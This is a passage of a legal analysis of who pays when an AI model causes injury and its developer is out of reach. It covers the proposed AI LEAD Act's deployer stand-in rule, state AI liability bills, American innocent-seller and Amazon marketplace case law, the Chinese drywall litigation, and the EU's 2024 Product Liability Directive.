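The bill defines a deployer as anyone who "uses or operates" an AI system, for other people or for their own "personal or commercial use". It has no exemption for small businesses, non-profits or individuals, and its definition of a person includes government bodies. A man who runs a downloaded model on his laptop, asks it about his neighbour's pills and passes on the answer is therefore a deployer. If the neighbour is hospitalised and nobody can reach the developer, section 302(a) covers the man as fully as it covers a hospital chain, though perhaps no lawyer would bother to sue him, and the word "may" might give a judge room to refuse.

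One injury can also involve several deployers. If a clinic subscribes to the medication app and a nurse reads a wrong dose off the screen, both the app company and the clinic use or operate the system. A model-serving platform that runs the weights for the app company arguably does too. The bill refers to "the deployer" in the singular and does not specify which one should stand in first, so a claimant would presumably choose the one with the most insurance.

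### Injuries from before the Act

Section 501 applies the Act to any lawsuit filed after enactment, even if the injury and the conduct behind it came earlier. A company that chose a model in 2024, when it had no particular reason to care who would be liable for it, could be held liable in place of the model's developer years later. The company cannot change that choice, so for past injuries the rule only shifts who bears the loss. A claimant would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause.

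In the same alert, Barnes & Thornburg warn of "potential due process and fairness concerns". Courts presume that a statute does not apply to past events unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, and section 501 is clear. The Constitution also limits retroactive liability, but less strictly. In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld a law that made coal companies pay for lung disease in miners who had left the industry before the law passed. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Court blocked a law that charged a company for the health care of miners it had stopped employing decades earlier. The justices could not agree on a reason, so it is hard to predict how the Court would treat a deployer.

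### The dosing example under the Act

The user sues the 40-person company in federal court. Section 102 probably does not apply, because the company left the model unmodified and the laboratory released it for general use. If the laboratory had said not to rely on the model for medical purposes, the user could argue that the company intentionally misused it and would not need the stand-in rule. The user shows that the laboratory does no business in the United States beyond posting weights online, which satisfies the jurisdiction trigger.

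The user then has to prove a defect. Open weights make this easier because an expert can download the same files the company used and measure how often the model gets this kind of dose wrong. If the jury finds the model defective and unreasonably dangerous, the company owes $2 million and may also owe the user's reasonable legal fees, which American claimants normally pay themselves. If the weights came from a pseudonymous uploader, the catch-all applies instead, and the rest of the case is the same.

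The user may have a shorter route, which is to sue the company as the developer *of the app*. The bill defines a developer as a person who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system, and an AI system as almost any software that uses algorithms to make or support recommendations, which includes the medication app. If the user sued on that basis, the company could not avoid liability by showing that the laboratory that made the model is solvent.

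The company would respond that it only built an interface for someone else's system, and that such a broad reading would leave few deployers for section 102(c) to protect. If courts sided with the user, the stand-in rule would matter mainly to businesses that run software they did not build, such as the clinic.

### Bills in Maryland, Vermont and Illinois

Legislators in three states introduced bills in 2026 that share much of the AI LEAD Act's vocabulary but have no stand-in rule. House Bill 712, the Maryland General Assembly's *Civil Actions* (2026), comes closest in wording. Under it, a deployer "may be held liable in place of a developer", but only if the deployer made a material and substantial change to the product, or intentionally misused it contrary to an express warranty and so caused the harm. Whether the developer can be sued does not matter. The Vermont General Assembly's *H.792*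 (2026) and Illinois Senate Bill 3590, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), set almost the same two conditions.

The medication company did neither of these things, so it would owe nothing under any of the three bills. The user could rely only on ordinary state law, which all three preserve, and would face the practical difficulty of suing a laboratory in China.

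All three bills also exclude small deployers, defined as those with fewer than 20 employees or fewer than 10,000 users. Either condition is enough, so the medication company, with 40 employees, would still be exempt if its app had 9,000 users.

The bills differ more when the deployer has changed the model. Suppose again that the jury blames the laboratory for 80% of the harm and the company for 20%. Under the Vermont and Illinois bills, the company's damages fall by whatever share it can prove the developer's violation caused. If it proves the full 80%, it pays $400,000 and the user goes without the other $1.6 million. Under section 302, the company would pay the whole $2 million. It would also pay the whole amount in Vermont or Illinois if it could not prove that the laboratory was careless, and it has no better access to the laboratory's files than the user has. Maryland's bill has no such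 reduction.

| Bill | Company's debt if it left the model unmodified | Company's debt if it substantially changed the model | Small deployers excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | $2 million | $2 million | No |
| Maryland HB 712 | Nothing | Probably $2 million | Yes |
| Vermont H.792 | Nothing | $400,000 if it proves the laboratory's share | Yes |
| Illinois SB 3590 | Nothing | $400,000 if it proves the laboratory's share | Yes |

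The table applies if the laboratory never pays, the user proves the rest of the case and the company has more than 10,000 users. It leaves out negligence claims under existing state law.

Maryland's House Bill 712 would also help a user who was partly at fault. Maryland is one of the few places in the United States where a claimant who was even slightly careless can lose the whole claim. A user who took the app's dose without reading the label on the bottle might lose for that reason. Under the bill, the user's share of the fault would only reduce the award.

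Under the Illinois bill as introduced, a court would presume that a product is *not* defective "if and only if" the deployer has taken certain steps. A deployer that tests nothing would lose this presumption, but the claimant would still have to prove the defect. A published account by Warnick, a lawyer at the Chicago firm Johnson & Bell, differs from the bill's text. It says courts would presume a high-impact system defective if its deployer had no record of testing it and managing its risks.

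The Illinois bill is also muddled. One version of its presumption requires "that deployer" to keep a data sheet about the model's training data, which a company using someone else's weights often could not do. Vermont's bill applies a nearly identical list to developers, so the Illinois drafters probably meant developers too. A separate presumption in the Illinois bill requires only a sensible risk management policy, which a 40-person company could realistically adopt.

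A different Illinois proposal, House Bill 5044, would go further than section 302. As Warnick describes it, the bill would make anyone who creates or distributes a chatbot, or makes one available, strictly liable for the injuries the chatbot causes. If the medication app counts as a chatbot, the company would owe the full $2 million whether or not the laboratory could pay. The bill went back to the House Rules Committee, which usually means a bill has stalled.

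Illinois legislators have also proposed something like a stand-in rule for physical goods. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), Senate Bill 1671 would make online marketplaces and their sellers jointly and severally liable with the manufacturer for products made outside the United States. Unlike section 302, the bill would apply even when the manufacturer can be found and can pay.

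### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published two model bills for state legislatures in July 2026. Its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* treats the developer of a powerful general-purpose model as a product manufacturer. It also makes any developer, distributor or deployer in the "value chain" jointly and severally liable for harm from a defective model, "to the extent the person's acts or omissions were a proximate cause".

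The medication company made the model available to patients, so a jury could easily find that its conduct was a proximate cause of the injury. The company could then owe the whole $2 million even if the laboratory were also a defendant and able to pay. The phrase "to the extent" might instead limit the company to its own share, much like the awkward wording in section 302(c). Either way, the company's liability depends on what it contributed to the injury, and the laboratory's absence changes only the company's chances of getting money back.

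The model bill also lets the user sue a distributor, which includes a business that hosts a model for others to use, such as Hugging Face. Hugging Face could argue that it was too remote from one wrong dose, because the bill's value chain excludes anyone whose contribution no reasonable jury could call a proximate cause. But it is an American company with far more money than a 40-person start-up, and the AI LEAD Act offers no obvious claim against it.

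Two other differences favour deployers. The model bill covers only harm that occurs after it takes effect, and it voids any contract term that makes another business in the chain reimburse the developer for liability under the bill. A court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to keep safety records for six years, but this provision does not apply to deployers. The bill covers a model this powerful only if it can also work across at least two kinds of cognitive task, so a tool built only for calculating doses would fall outside it.

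### Senator Blackburn's draft

In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was circulating a discussion draft of a much larger package that includes the AI LEAD Act. The draft's title is abbreviated as TRUMP AMERICA AI.

The draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act keeps the stand-in rule almost word for word as section 732, with the same three triggers and the same conditions for dismissal. Section 712(c), which protects deployers that merely own or use a system, is again "subject to" it. The official summary, the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, leaves the rule out. It states that a deployer "could also be held liable" if it substantially modifies a system or intentionally misuses it, and gives no other ground.

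The draft drops the clause that applies the law to earlier injuries. Without a clear instruction from Congress, courts would probably not apply the new liability to earlier events. The law would take effect 180 days after enactment, so deployers would have that long to find out who made their models.

### Where the bills stand

None of these bills is law. The AI LEAD Act has not advanced in the Senate since it was referred to the Judiciary Committee on the day Durbin introduced it. PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, lists Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, and Angus King, an independent from Maine, as cosponsors from March 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Durbin did not run for re-election, so another senator would have to reintroduce it.

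Blackburn's text was still a discussion draft when her office published endorsements of it in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*. The Authors Guild, for example, praised it for protecting human creators, which is unrelated to deployers.

As of July 2026, Manatt Health had found no state that had passed a bill on liability for harm from AI tools. Maryland's House Bill 712 and Vermont's H.792 have presumably lapsed, because Maryland's session ended in April and Vermont's legislators have finished the last regular session of their two-year term. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3590* (2026) shows the bill under "AI and Social Media" from February, with a committee deadline that the Senate extended to 24 April. A near-identical bill from another senator, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), had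 the same deadline. Warnick reports that both Illinois bills stayed active into the later stages of the spring session. They can formally survive until the legislature's term ends in January 2027.

Washington has since turned to AI agents that cause harm without being told to. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules, but that experts doubt existing law covers such agents. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make both operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third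 parties to sue developers.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a fourth proposal, a draft from Senate negotiators that would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws, which could include some of the state bills. The AI LEAD Act would instead leave states free to adopt stronger protections. If that Act became law, a Vermont user whose state claim was worth only $400,000 could bring the federal claim against the deployer instead.

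### Arguments about the stand-in rule

The public debate over the AI LEAD Act has mostly been about developers. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley argued that parents can sue the maker of a toy car that breaks and injures their child, and that AI should be no different. The comparison supports section 101, but it doesn't directly address who should pay when the maker is a foreign manufacturer that ignores American courts.

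The best argument for section 302 is that even if the user and the medication company are both blameless, one of them has to bear the loss, and the company is better placed to do so. It chose the model, earns money from it, and can buy insurance or raise its prices a little. The user probably never knew which model was inside the app. Without such a rule, companies that use a foreign laboratory's model could also have an advantage over those that use a domestic one, because users injured by the foreign model would have nobody to sue for its defects.

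However, the deployer has little control over the model whose harms it must pay for. The Future of Life Institute's model bill contains a finding that deployers have "limited ability to test, safeguard, or avoid" the harms of the underlying model, while developers have nearly exclusive access to the information that matters. The institute aimed this finding at contracts through which developers push liability onto their customers, but the reasoning applies equally to a statute that does so. The finding weakens the argument that liability will lead deployers to fix the model, but it does not mean that deployers should pay nothing. The institute's bill makes them jointly liable when they help to cause the harm.

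The compensation argument is strong for a business with customers and insurance, but very weak for a man using his laptop to help a sick neighbour. It is weaker still for injuries that happened before anyone could have known about the rule. The sponsors could limit section 302 to commercial deployers and future injuries and still cover the dosing example. A small-business exemption is a harder choice. With Maryland's threshold of 10,000 users, it would protect many of the firms least able to pay, but again leave their injured customers with nobody to collect from.

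## What American law does when a manufacturer is out of reach

American courts and legislatures have spent decades deciding who pays when nobody can sue the maker of a defective product. Their rules, which mostly concern shops, importers and builders, are the closest American precedent for making a deployer pay in a developer's place.

### Why shops became liable for what they sell

In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), a defective car injured its driver, who sued both Ford and the dealership. The California Supreme Court held both companies strictly liable, even though Ford had left the final safety inspection to the dealership and the dealership's sales contract disclaimed liability for personal injuries. *In search of a remedy*, Feeney's law review note on defective Chinese imports, reports that most states then adopted the same rule for wholesalers, distributors and retailers.

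Justice Traynor reasoned that retailers are part of the business that brings a product to the public, so they should share the cost of the injuries it causes. He added that retailers can press manufacturers to make safer goods, and that in some cases an injured customer has no realistic way to sue anyone else in the supply chain. The difficulty of suing some manufacturers was therefore part of the argument for seller liability from the start. Supporters also argued that a blameless retailer would lose little, because it could usually recover the money from the manufacturer.

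Critics replied that a shop selling sealed boxes has no way to prevent defects, so the rule makes it an insurer of other companies' work. The shop is also poorly equipped to defend a design it knows nothing about. To get its money back, it must bring a second lawsuit and prove that the product was already defective when it left the factory. Deployers can make most of these objections to section 302 of the AI LEAD Act.

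### Innocent-seller laws and the 1979 Model Act

In the mid-1970s, businesses complained that product liability insurance was becoming expensive and hard to find. A federal task force could not establish that more or larger claims explained the higher premiums, according to the Michigan Law Revision Commission's *Seventeenth Annual Report* (1982). Many legislatures still passed innocent-seller laws, which free a seller from liability for a defect it did not cause. Colorado's law of June 1977 already had an exception for cases in which a court could not get jurisdiction over the manufacturer, according to a list of state reforms at the Reagan Library.

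The task force's work led to the Model Uniform Product Liability Act of 1979, a template for state legislatures. Under section 105, a seller is ordinarily liable only for its own carelessness or for its own express promises about the product. It takes on the manufacturer's full liability in three situations:

- The claimant cannot serve the manufacturer under the laws of the claimant's home state.
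- A court has declared the manufacturer insolvent, meaning unable to pay its debts as they fall due.
- The court finds it "highly probable" that the claimant could not enforce a judgment against the manufacturer.

The third situation covers a laboratory that is worth billions of dollars but keeps no assets in the United States, a case the AI LEAD Act may miss. But the Model Act does not mention unknown manufacturers. The Michigan commission noticed this gap because of DES, a drug that many companies had sold and whose victims often could not tell which company had made their pills. Under the Model Act, someone injured by a pseudonymous uploader's model would have to argue that a manufacturer who cannot be identified also cannot be served with process.

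The commission also doubted that Michigan needed "back-up" defendants. The task force had found no case in which a manufacturer failed to pay a product liability judgment, and Michigan's courts already had broad power over companies based elsewhere. If unpaid judgments became a problem, the commission preferred a public fund. These doubts were reasonable in 1982, when Americans bought far fewer goods from China.

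### How many states bring the seller back

*COVID-19 Product Liability And The 'Innocent Seller'* (Campbell, Damron and Dennis, 2020) counts at least 24 states with innocent-seller laws. It reports that in most of them, the seller loses its protection if the manufacturer is outside the court's jurisdiction or cannot pay.

The entries in the Congressional Research Service's 50-state survey, *Selected Products Liability Issues* (2005), show that 14 states keep the seller liable in at least one of those situations: Colorado, Delaware, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Kentucky, Minnesota, Missouri, New Jersey, North Carolina, North Dakota, Ohio, Tennessee and Washington. The survey omits the Texas and Illinois statutes, and *Solely a Savings Clause, Not an Exception* (Prater, Doss and colleagues, 2019) adds West Virginia. Including these three states brings the total to at least 17.

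The details vary enough to change who pays:

| State | When a blameless retailer is strictly liable for the maker's defect |
|---|---|
| California, Florida, New York, Pennsylvania | Always, because they have no innocent-seller law |
| Colorado | If the court cannot get jurisdiction over the maker |
| Texas | If the maker is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction |
| Kansas | Unless the claimant can serve the maker and is reasonably certain to collect |
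| Illinois | If the maker has disappeared, is beyond the court's reach or cannot pay |
| Alabama | If nobody can identify the maker |
| Georgia, Nebraska, South Dakota | Never |

Assuming for now that the medication company is a mere retailer, Alabama's law would treat the two versions of the dosing example differently. The company would remain a defendant if the model came from a pseudonymous uploader, but would be dismissed if it could name the Chinese laboratory. The injured user would then have to pursue the laboratory.

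Congress considered a version with no such exception. The Innocent Sellers Fairness Act, a 2007 bill described in Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Navigating the (Safe) Harbor of Innocent Sellers and Sealed Containers*, would have freed sellers nationwide from liability unless they had made, helped design, installed or altered the product, or improperly promised something about it. Sellers would have been protected even if the manufacturer was insolvent or foreign. The bill failed, and Congress has never adopted a national rule either way.

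States also differ on who must prove whether the manufacturer is out of reach. In Kansas, as Campbell and colleagues explain, the seller must show that the claimant can serve the manufacturer, while in Illinois the claimant must show that the manufacturer cannot be served. Section 302 does not specify who bears this burden.

Illinois has also dealt with manufacturers that lose in court and then don't pay. A seller there can be dismissed from a case by naming the manufacturer, but the claimant can later ask to bring the seller back. Goldberg Segalla's *Product Liability* describes a claimant who already had a default judgment when the trial court dismissed another defendant, U.S. Battery, and who soon asked the court to reinstate that company. In *Cassidy v. China Vitamins* (2018), a worker could not collect a default judgment of about $9 million from a Chinese manufacturer. The Illinois Supreme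 Court held that a claimant in his position could bring back the American distributor without proving that the manufacturer was bankrupt or defunct. The test in the Illinois statute is whether the manufacturer is "unable to satisfy any judgment", wording close to that of section 302(b). A federal judge could borrow the court's reasoning to keep a deployer in the case when its developer is rich but has no assets within reach.

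### Texas and the manufacturer that does not answer

Section 82.003 of the *Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code* protects a seller that did not make the product from liability unless the claimant proves one of seven exceptions. Six concern the seller's involvement, such as altering the product, controlling an inadequate warning or knowing about the defect. The seventh applies if the manufacturer is insolvent or "not subject to the jurisdiction of the court".

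A claimant can find it hard to prove that a court lacks jurisdiction over a manufacturer that has not appeared in the case. Johnnie Dennis was injured when a stool made by a Taiwanese manufacturer collapsed under him in a shop. The trial court rejected his claim against the retailer because it thought he had too little evidence on whether Texas had jurisdiction over the manufacturer, which was not a party to the case. Dennis appealed, and the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas revived his claim in 2008.

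The statute has a shortcut for this. If the claimant serves an out-of-state manufacturer through the Texas secretary of state and the manufacturer does not respond in time, the court must treat the manufacturer as outside its jurisdiction. The seller cannot rebut this with evidence that the manufacturer does a lot of business in Texas. The seller can avoid this result only by securing jurisdiction over the manufacturer.

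The shortcut can apply to American companies too. In *Fields v. Klatt Hardware & Lumber*, a customer said drain cleaner had splashed out of the bottle and burned her hands and arms. The manufacturer was in Colorado and ignored the lawsuit, according to Quimbee's *Fields v. Klatt Hardware & Lumber, Inc*.

This presumption makes sense for a shop, which bought the product and may have a contract, a contact and future orders to bargain with. A deployer that downloaded free weights has less influence. If Congress added the same presumption to the AI LEAD Act, the user in the dosing example could satisfy the jurisdiction trigger by serving the laboratory and waiting. The medication company would then have to get a response from a laboratory it has never dealt with.

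The seventh exception in Texas law does not apply if a solvent foreign manufacturer appears in court, loses and refuses to pay, although the Model Act's third situation would cover that case.

### Is Amazon a seller?

These rules apply only to sellers, and for several years courts disagreed about whether Amazon was one. About half the goods on its website come from other merchants, many of them abroad. Amazon shows the listing and takes the payment. Under a programme called Fulfillment by Amazon, it also stores and ships the product, while the merchant keeps legal title until the customer buys it.

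Heather Oberdorf was walking her dog in Pennsylvania when a ring on its collar broke. The retractable leash sprang back into her face and permanently blinded her in one eye. She had bought the collar through Amazon from a merchant called The Furry Gang, which neither she nor Amazon could find. In *Oberdorf v. Amazon* (2019), two of three judges on the Third Circuit held that Amazon was a seller under Pennsylvania law. They reasoned that no one else was available to compensate her, that liability would encourage safety, that Amazon was better placed than customers to keep dangerous goods off the market, and that it could spread the cost.

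The full court set the decision aside and asked Pennsylvania's Supreme Court to resolve the question, but the parties settled in 2020 before that court answered.

*Bolger v. Amazon* (2020) had a more lasting effect. Angela Bolger bought a replacement laptop battery from Lenoge Technology, a Hong Kong company listed on Amazon as "E-Life". The battery exploded and badly burned her. Lenoge did not appear in court. A California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable, whatever its role was called, because it had stored the battery, taken Bolger's payment and shipped the battery in Amazon packaging. The court drew on the reasons in *Vandermark*, including that nobody else might be available to pay. California's Supreme Court declined to review the decision, and in 2021 another appeals court applied similar reasoning to a hoverboard that Amazon had not stored or shipped.

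Texas reached the opposite result in 2021. Morgan McMillan's 19-month-old daughter opened a remote control and swallowed its battery, which permanently damaged her oesophagus. The Amazon listing named the merchant as "USA Shopping 7693", and Amazon identified the account holder as Hu Xi Jie, with an address in China. McMillan tried to serve Hu through the Texas secretary of state and got no reply. The federal trial judge thought McMillan had taken the first steps needed to trigger the exception for unreachable manufacturers, and refused to dismiss her claim against Amazon.

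A federal appeals court then asked the Supreme Court of Texas whether Amazon was a seller. In *Amazon.com, Incorporated v. Morgan McMillan*, five justices said no and two dissented. The majority held that when a customer gets a product through an ordinary sale, the only sellers are those who gave up title to it somewhere along the chain of distribution. Amazon never held title to the remote control, so its control over payment and delivery did not make it a seller. Hu's absence did not change the result, because the exception can restore liability only to a company that was already a seller.

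Other courts have also divided. The Supreme Court of Texas cites decisions in Amazon's favor under the laws of Arizona, Maryland and Tennessee. But a federal judge in New Jersey held in 2022 that Amazon was a seller under that state's statute, according to White and Williams' *Amazon Can Be Held Strictly Liable as a Product Seller*. Norris McLaughlin's *Amazon Can Have Products Liability as a "Product Seller"* reports that the merchant was a company in Shenzhen.

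The courts that ruled against Amazon gave weight to the fact that the victim had no one else to sue. Once the Texas court had decided what "seller" meant, it left the problem of victims with no other defendant to the legislature. Its rule is easier for businesses to apply, but it lets a company avoid strict liability by arranging its contracts so that it never owns the goods.

### The Illinois marketplace bill

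The Illinois General Assembly's *SB1671* (2025) would settle by statute whether marketplaces are liable for products made abroad, by making them share that liability. The bill would extend the liability to any "high-volume third-party seller" and would apply only to claims that arise after it takes effect.

The bill's wording leaves it unclear whether marketplaces would be liable under the bill itself. The new paragraph would be added to the existing innocent-seller law, which states that nothing in it creates a claim in strict liability "or any other legal theory". A marketplace could argue that the bill only removes a way out of a lawsuit, and that a claimant must still find another rule that makes the marketplace liable. But the bill describes these businesses as "jointly and severally liable", which suggests that the sponsors intended the bill itself to make them liable.

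The bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Assignments Committee in February 2025. Warnick points out that Illinois sellers already face much of the exposure, because they cannot use the current dismissal procedure when nobody can identify or serve the foreign manufacturer. That already helps a claimant against an ordinary retailer, so the bill would matter more against a marketplace that denies being a seller.

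### Chinese drywall

The largest test of what happens when manufacturers are abroad involved drywall, the plaster panels that line most American homes. Builders ran short of it during the housing boom and after the 2005 hurricanes, so they imported large quantities from China. Some panels gave off sulphur gases that smelled of rotten eggs, corroded copper wiring and ruined air conditioners.

Homeowners began suing in early 2009, naming whichever builders, installers, suppliers, importers and manufacturers they could identify. That June a judicial panel sent the federal cases to one judge in New Orleans, Eldon Fallon.

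The two main groups of manufacturers responded differently to the lawsuits. Knauf, a German company whose Chinese subsidiary had made some of the panels, took part in the litigation and began a pilot repair programme in 2010. Taishan Gypsum, which belonged to a Chinese state-controlled group, ignored the suits.

Seven Virginia families won a default judgment against Taishan, and in spring 2010 Judge Fallon awarded them about $2.6 million. Taishan then appeared, about a year into the litigation and just before its time to appeal ran out, and argued that the court had no jurisdiction over it. The parties spent the next two years gathering evidence about its American sales. Judge Fallon ruled against Taishan in September 2012, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the court's jurisdiction in two decisions in 2014, almost five years after the litigation began.

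Even then Taishan did not pay. In July 2014 it failed to attend a hearing about its assets, and Judge Fallon held it in contempt. He barred Taishan and its affiliates from doing business in the United States until Taishan took part in the case, with a penalty of a quarter of the year's profits for violating the ban. Taishan returned in early 2015 and paid the seven families, nearly six years after they sued. The state-owned company at the top of Taishan's corporate group got out of the litigation in 2016 by claiming sovereign immunity, which protects foreign governments from most lawsuits.

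Companies closer to the homeowners had settled years earlier:

| Who paid | Approximate amount | Year of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Interior Exterior, a Louisiana supplier | $8 million | 2011 |
| Banner, a Florida supplier | $55 million | 2011 |
| Knauf | Repairs without a cap, valued at up to $1 billion | 2011 |
| Hundreds of other builders, installers, suppliers and insurers | $80 million | 2012 |
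| Taishan | $248 million | 2019 |

Much of the money the suppliers paid came from their insurers. Some builders also paid for repairs directly. Lennar, one of the country's largest, set aside about $80 million to fix homes it had sold.

Most of these payments were settlements, so the litigation did not establish that a blameless supplier must pay for an absent manufacturer. State laws also differed. According to the Congressional Research Service survey, Florida held sellers strictly liable, while Louisiana and Virginia did not. Still, the local companies paid long before Taishan did, and homeowners who depended on Taishan waited about a decade for a general settlement.

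Taishan was also easier to pursue than the laboratory in the dosing example. It had sold drywall to a Virginia company and knew where the goods were going, which gave the court jurisdiction. Its affiliates had American business to lose. Thousands of homeowners shared the cost of suing it, whereas the user in the example has one claim worth $2 million. A laboratory that only posts weights online would lose much less by ignoring a contempt order, but one with paying American customers would have a reason to behave more like Knauf.

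### Is a company that sells an app like a shop?

The medication company resembles a retailer in the ways that mattered in *Vandermark*. It earns money by bringing the model to the public, it chose which model to offer, and it may be the only business the injured user can reach. It can also switch to another model if the first turns out to be dangerous.

A company using free model weights has less influence over its supplier than a shop does. A shop can cancel its orders, and a large chain can demand design changes, but the company has no orders to cancel, and the laboratory may not notice if it leaves. Texas law also requires a manufacturer to reimburse an innocent seller's losses and legal costs, but that is little use against a laboratory beyond the court's reach.

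In other respects the company is more responsible than a shop. A retailer typically sells a product unchanged, while the company wrote the model's instructions, built its interface and put its own name on the result. Texas counts the designer or assembler of a product as a manufacturer, and its innocent-seller law has a separate exception for a seller that installs one product in another if the installation causes the harm. The Model Act also treats a business that "holds itself out as a manufacturer" as one. If courts accept that the app is a product, the company may be unable to use an innocent-seller law. It could then be liable for a defective component in its own product even if the laboratory were able to pay.

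How the company supplies the app also matters. Users normally get permission to use an app, not title to it, so the Texas test for ordinary sales does not fit. But the Supreme Court of Texas has also treated some businesses as sellers when they did not sell the product, including a firm that rented out defective scaffolding and a distributor that gave away a sample of a hair product in the hope of future orders. An app subscription resembles the scaffolding rental, while the hair sample is closer to a laboratory giving its weights away to attract customers to its paid service.

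Businesses that mainly provide a service are usually not sellers. In 2016 the Texas Supreme Court held that a general contractor was not a seller of roof trusses because supplying them was incidental to its construction work (Jones Day, *General Contractor Not a "Seller" Entitled to Indemnity in Product Liability Case*, 2016). The Model Act similarly excludes professionals who use products in their work. A pharmacist who consults a model before advising a patient would probably be providing a service. The medication company has a weaker claim to this exclusion because its customers pay for the software.

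### Companies that only use the model

A company that uses a model internally is even less like a retailer. Suppose a clinic runs the Chinese laboratory's model on its own computers to check prescriptions, and the model misses an overdose. The clinic has used the model, much as a bakery uses an oven, but has not passed the model on to anyone.

Courts have generally refused to hold users of a defective product strictly liable for injuries it causes to others. In *Magrine v. Krasnica* (1967), a dentist's hypodermic needle broke in a patient's jaw because of a hidden flaw. The New Jersey court did not hold the dentist strictly liable, partly because the same rule would cover anyone whose tools broke and hurt somebody. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court reached a similar result in 1995 for a hospital and surgeon that had implanted a defective jaw prosthesis.

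The clinic could still be negligent if it relied on an untested model for dangerous drugs or ignored earlier mistakes. But product law requires little inspection by users. Under section 112 of the Model Act, a user has no duty to search a product for defects, although one who is injured after overlooking an obvious defect can recover less. Prater and colleagues, who defend companies for a living, argue that even for retailers, the burden of testing should rest with the designer or manufacturer. They can point to Alabama's statute, which does not list failure to test among the reasons for holding a seller liable.

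The exceptions for unreachable manufacturers do not extend to users either. They restore a liability that sellers had before legislatures intervened and that users never had. Product law therefore supports fallback liability only for businesses that supply the system to others. Section 302 would go further by treating the clinic, the medication company and the man helping his neighbour alike.

Congress could justify a broader rule by comparing the model to an employee instead of a needle. An employer pays when a worker carelessly injures someone on the job, even if the employer hired and supervised the worker with care. The clinic's model does work that a pharmacist might otherwise do, and the patient has no say in which of them checks the prescription. But an employer is liable whether or not anyone else can pay, so if this comparison is right, the clinic should be liable for the missed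 overdose even when the laboratory is solvent and in court.

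## The European order of liable parties

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lists in advance who is liable in place of a foreign manufacturer, so a company can find out before it sells anything whether it will be liable. In many American states, by contrast, a seller that is not at fault is liable for a manufacturer's defect only once it turns out that the injured person cannot recover from the manufacturer.

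The directive replaces one from 1985. It classifies software, including AI systems, as a product and imposes strict liability for defects that injure people. Each of the 27 member states must pass national laws to give the directive effect. Under Article 3, those laws cannot be stricter or more lenient than the directive unless its text allows it.

### Who is liable under Article 8

The manufacturer comes first. This means anyone who develops or makes a product, has somebody else make it, or puts their own name or trademark on it. Other parties are liable alongside the manufacturer or, further down the list, only when someone above them is missing:

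| Party | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer of the product | Whenever its product is defective |
| Manufacturer of a component | If the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer built it in or agreed to that |
| Importer | If the manufacturer is established outside the Union |
| Authorised representative, which acts for the manufacturer under a written mandate | If the manufacturer is established outside the Union |
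| Fulfilment service provider, which stores, packs or ships goods it does not own | If the manufacturer is established outside the Union and has no importer or authorised representative there |
| Distributor | If nobody can identify a liable party in the Union, and the distributor does not name one, or its own distributor, within a month of the injured person's request |
| Online platform | On the same terms as a distributor, but only if consumers would think that the platform, or a trader under its control, supplies the product |

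The importer's liability depends only on where the manufacturer is established. The injured person does not have to show that the manufacturer is insolvent, in hiding or outside the court's jurisdiction. An importer is liable on the same terms whether the app comes from a rich Californian company that answers every lawsuit or a Chinese laboratory that ignores them. The importer stays liable even if the manufacturer appears in court, whereas section 302(b) of the AI LEAD Act would let the deployer leave the case.

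This avoids disputes like the one that took up years of the Chinese drywall litigation, when Taishan contested the court's power over it. The disadvantage is that an importer may have to pay first and then seek the money from the manufacturer, even when the manufacturer would have paid the victim directly.

A developer's insolvency does not make anyone else liable. If a European laboratory goes bankrupt, a distributor can still avoid liability by naming the laboratory. The victim may then get nothing, unless the country has a compensation scheme.

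The list also fits physical goods better than downloads. Nobody stores, packs or ships an app, so there is no fulfilment service provider. Suppose the American medication company sells its app to a patient in Spain through its own website. The company puts the app on the European market itself, so there is no separate importer. If it has not appointed a representative either, the patient would have to pursue a company in the United States.

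If the patient got the app from an app store, the store might be liable as a distributor, or as a platform that appears to be the supplier. It would then have a month to name a liable party in the Union, but in this case there would be none. The directive's explanatory recitals exclude platforms that act as mere intermediaries between traders and consumers, so much would depend on how the store presents the app.

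### When the rules start and who has adopted them

The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A company places a product on the market when it first supplies it in the Union as part of a commercial activity, even for free. It puts a product into service when it first uses it commercially, if no one has already placed it on the market. The 1985 directive still covers older products. Until a correction in May 2026, the new directive's cutoff was a day later, so neither directive covered products launched on 9 December.

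An app launched in 2025 may still come under the new rules later, because recital 40 treats a product as newly supplied on the date of any update that substantially modifies it. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that modifying or updating an older product may bring it under the new directive. Replacing the app's model might count as a substantial modification.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass their laws, and at least four have done so. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in the summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed theirs, that twelve other countries had drafts, and that there was no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament then passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung*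 (2026).

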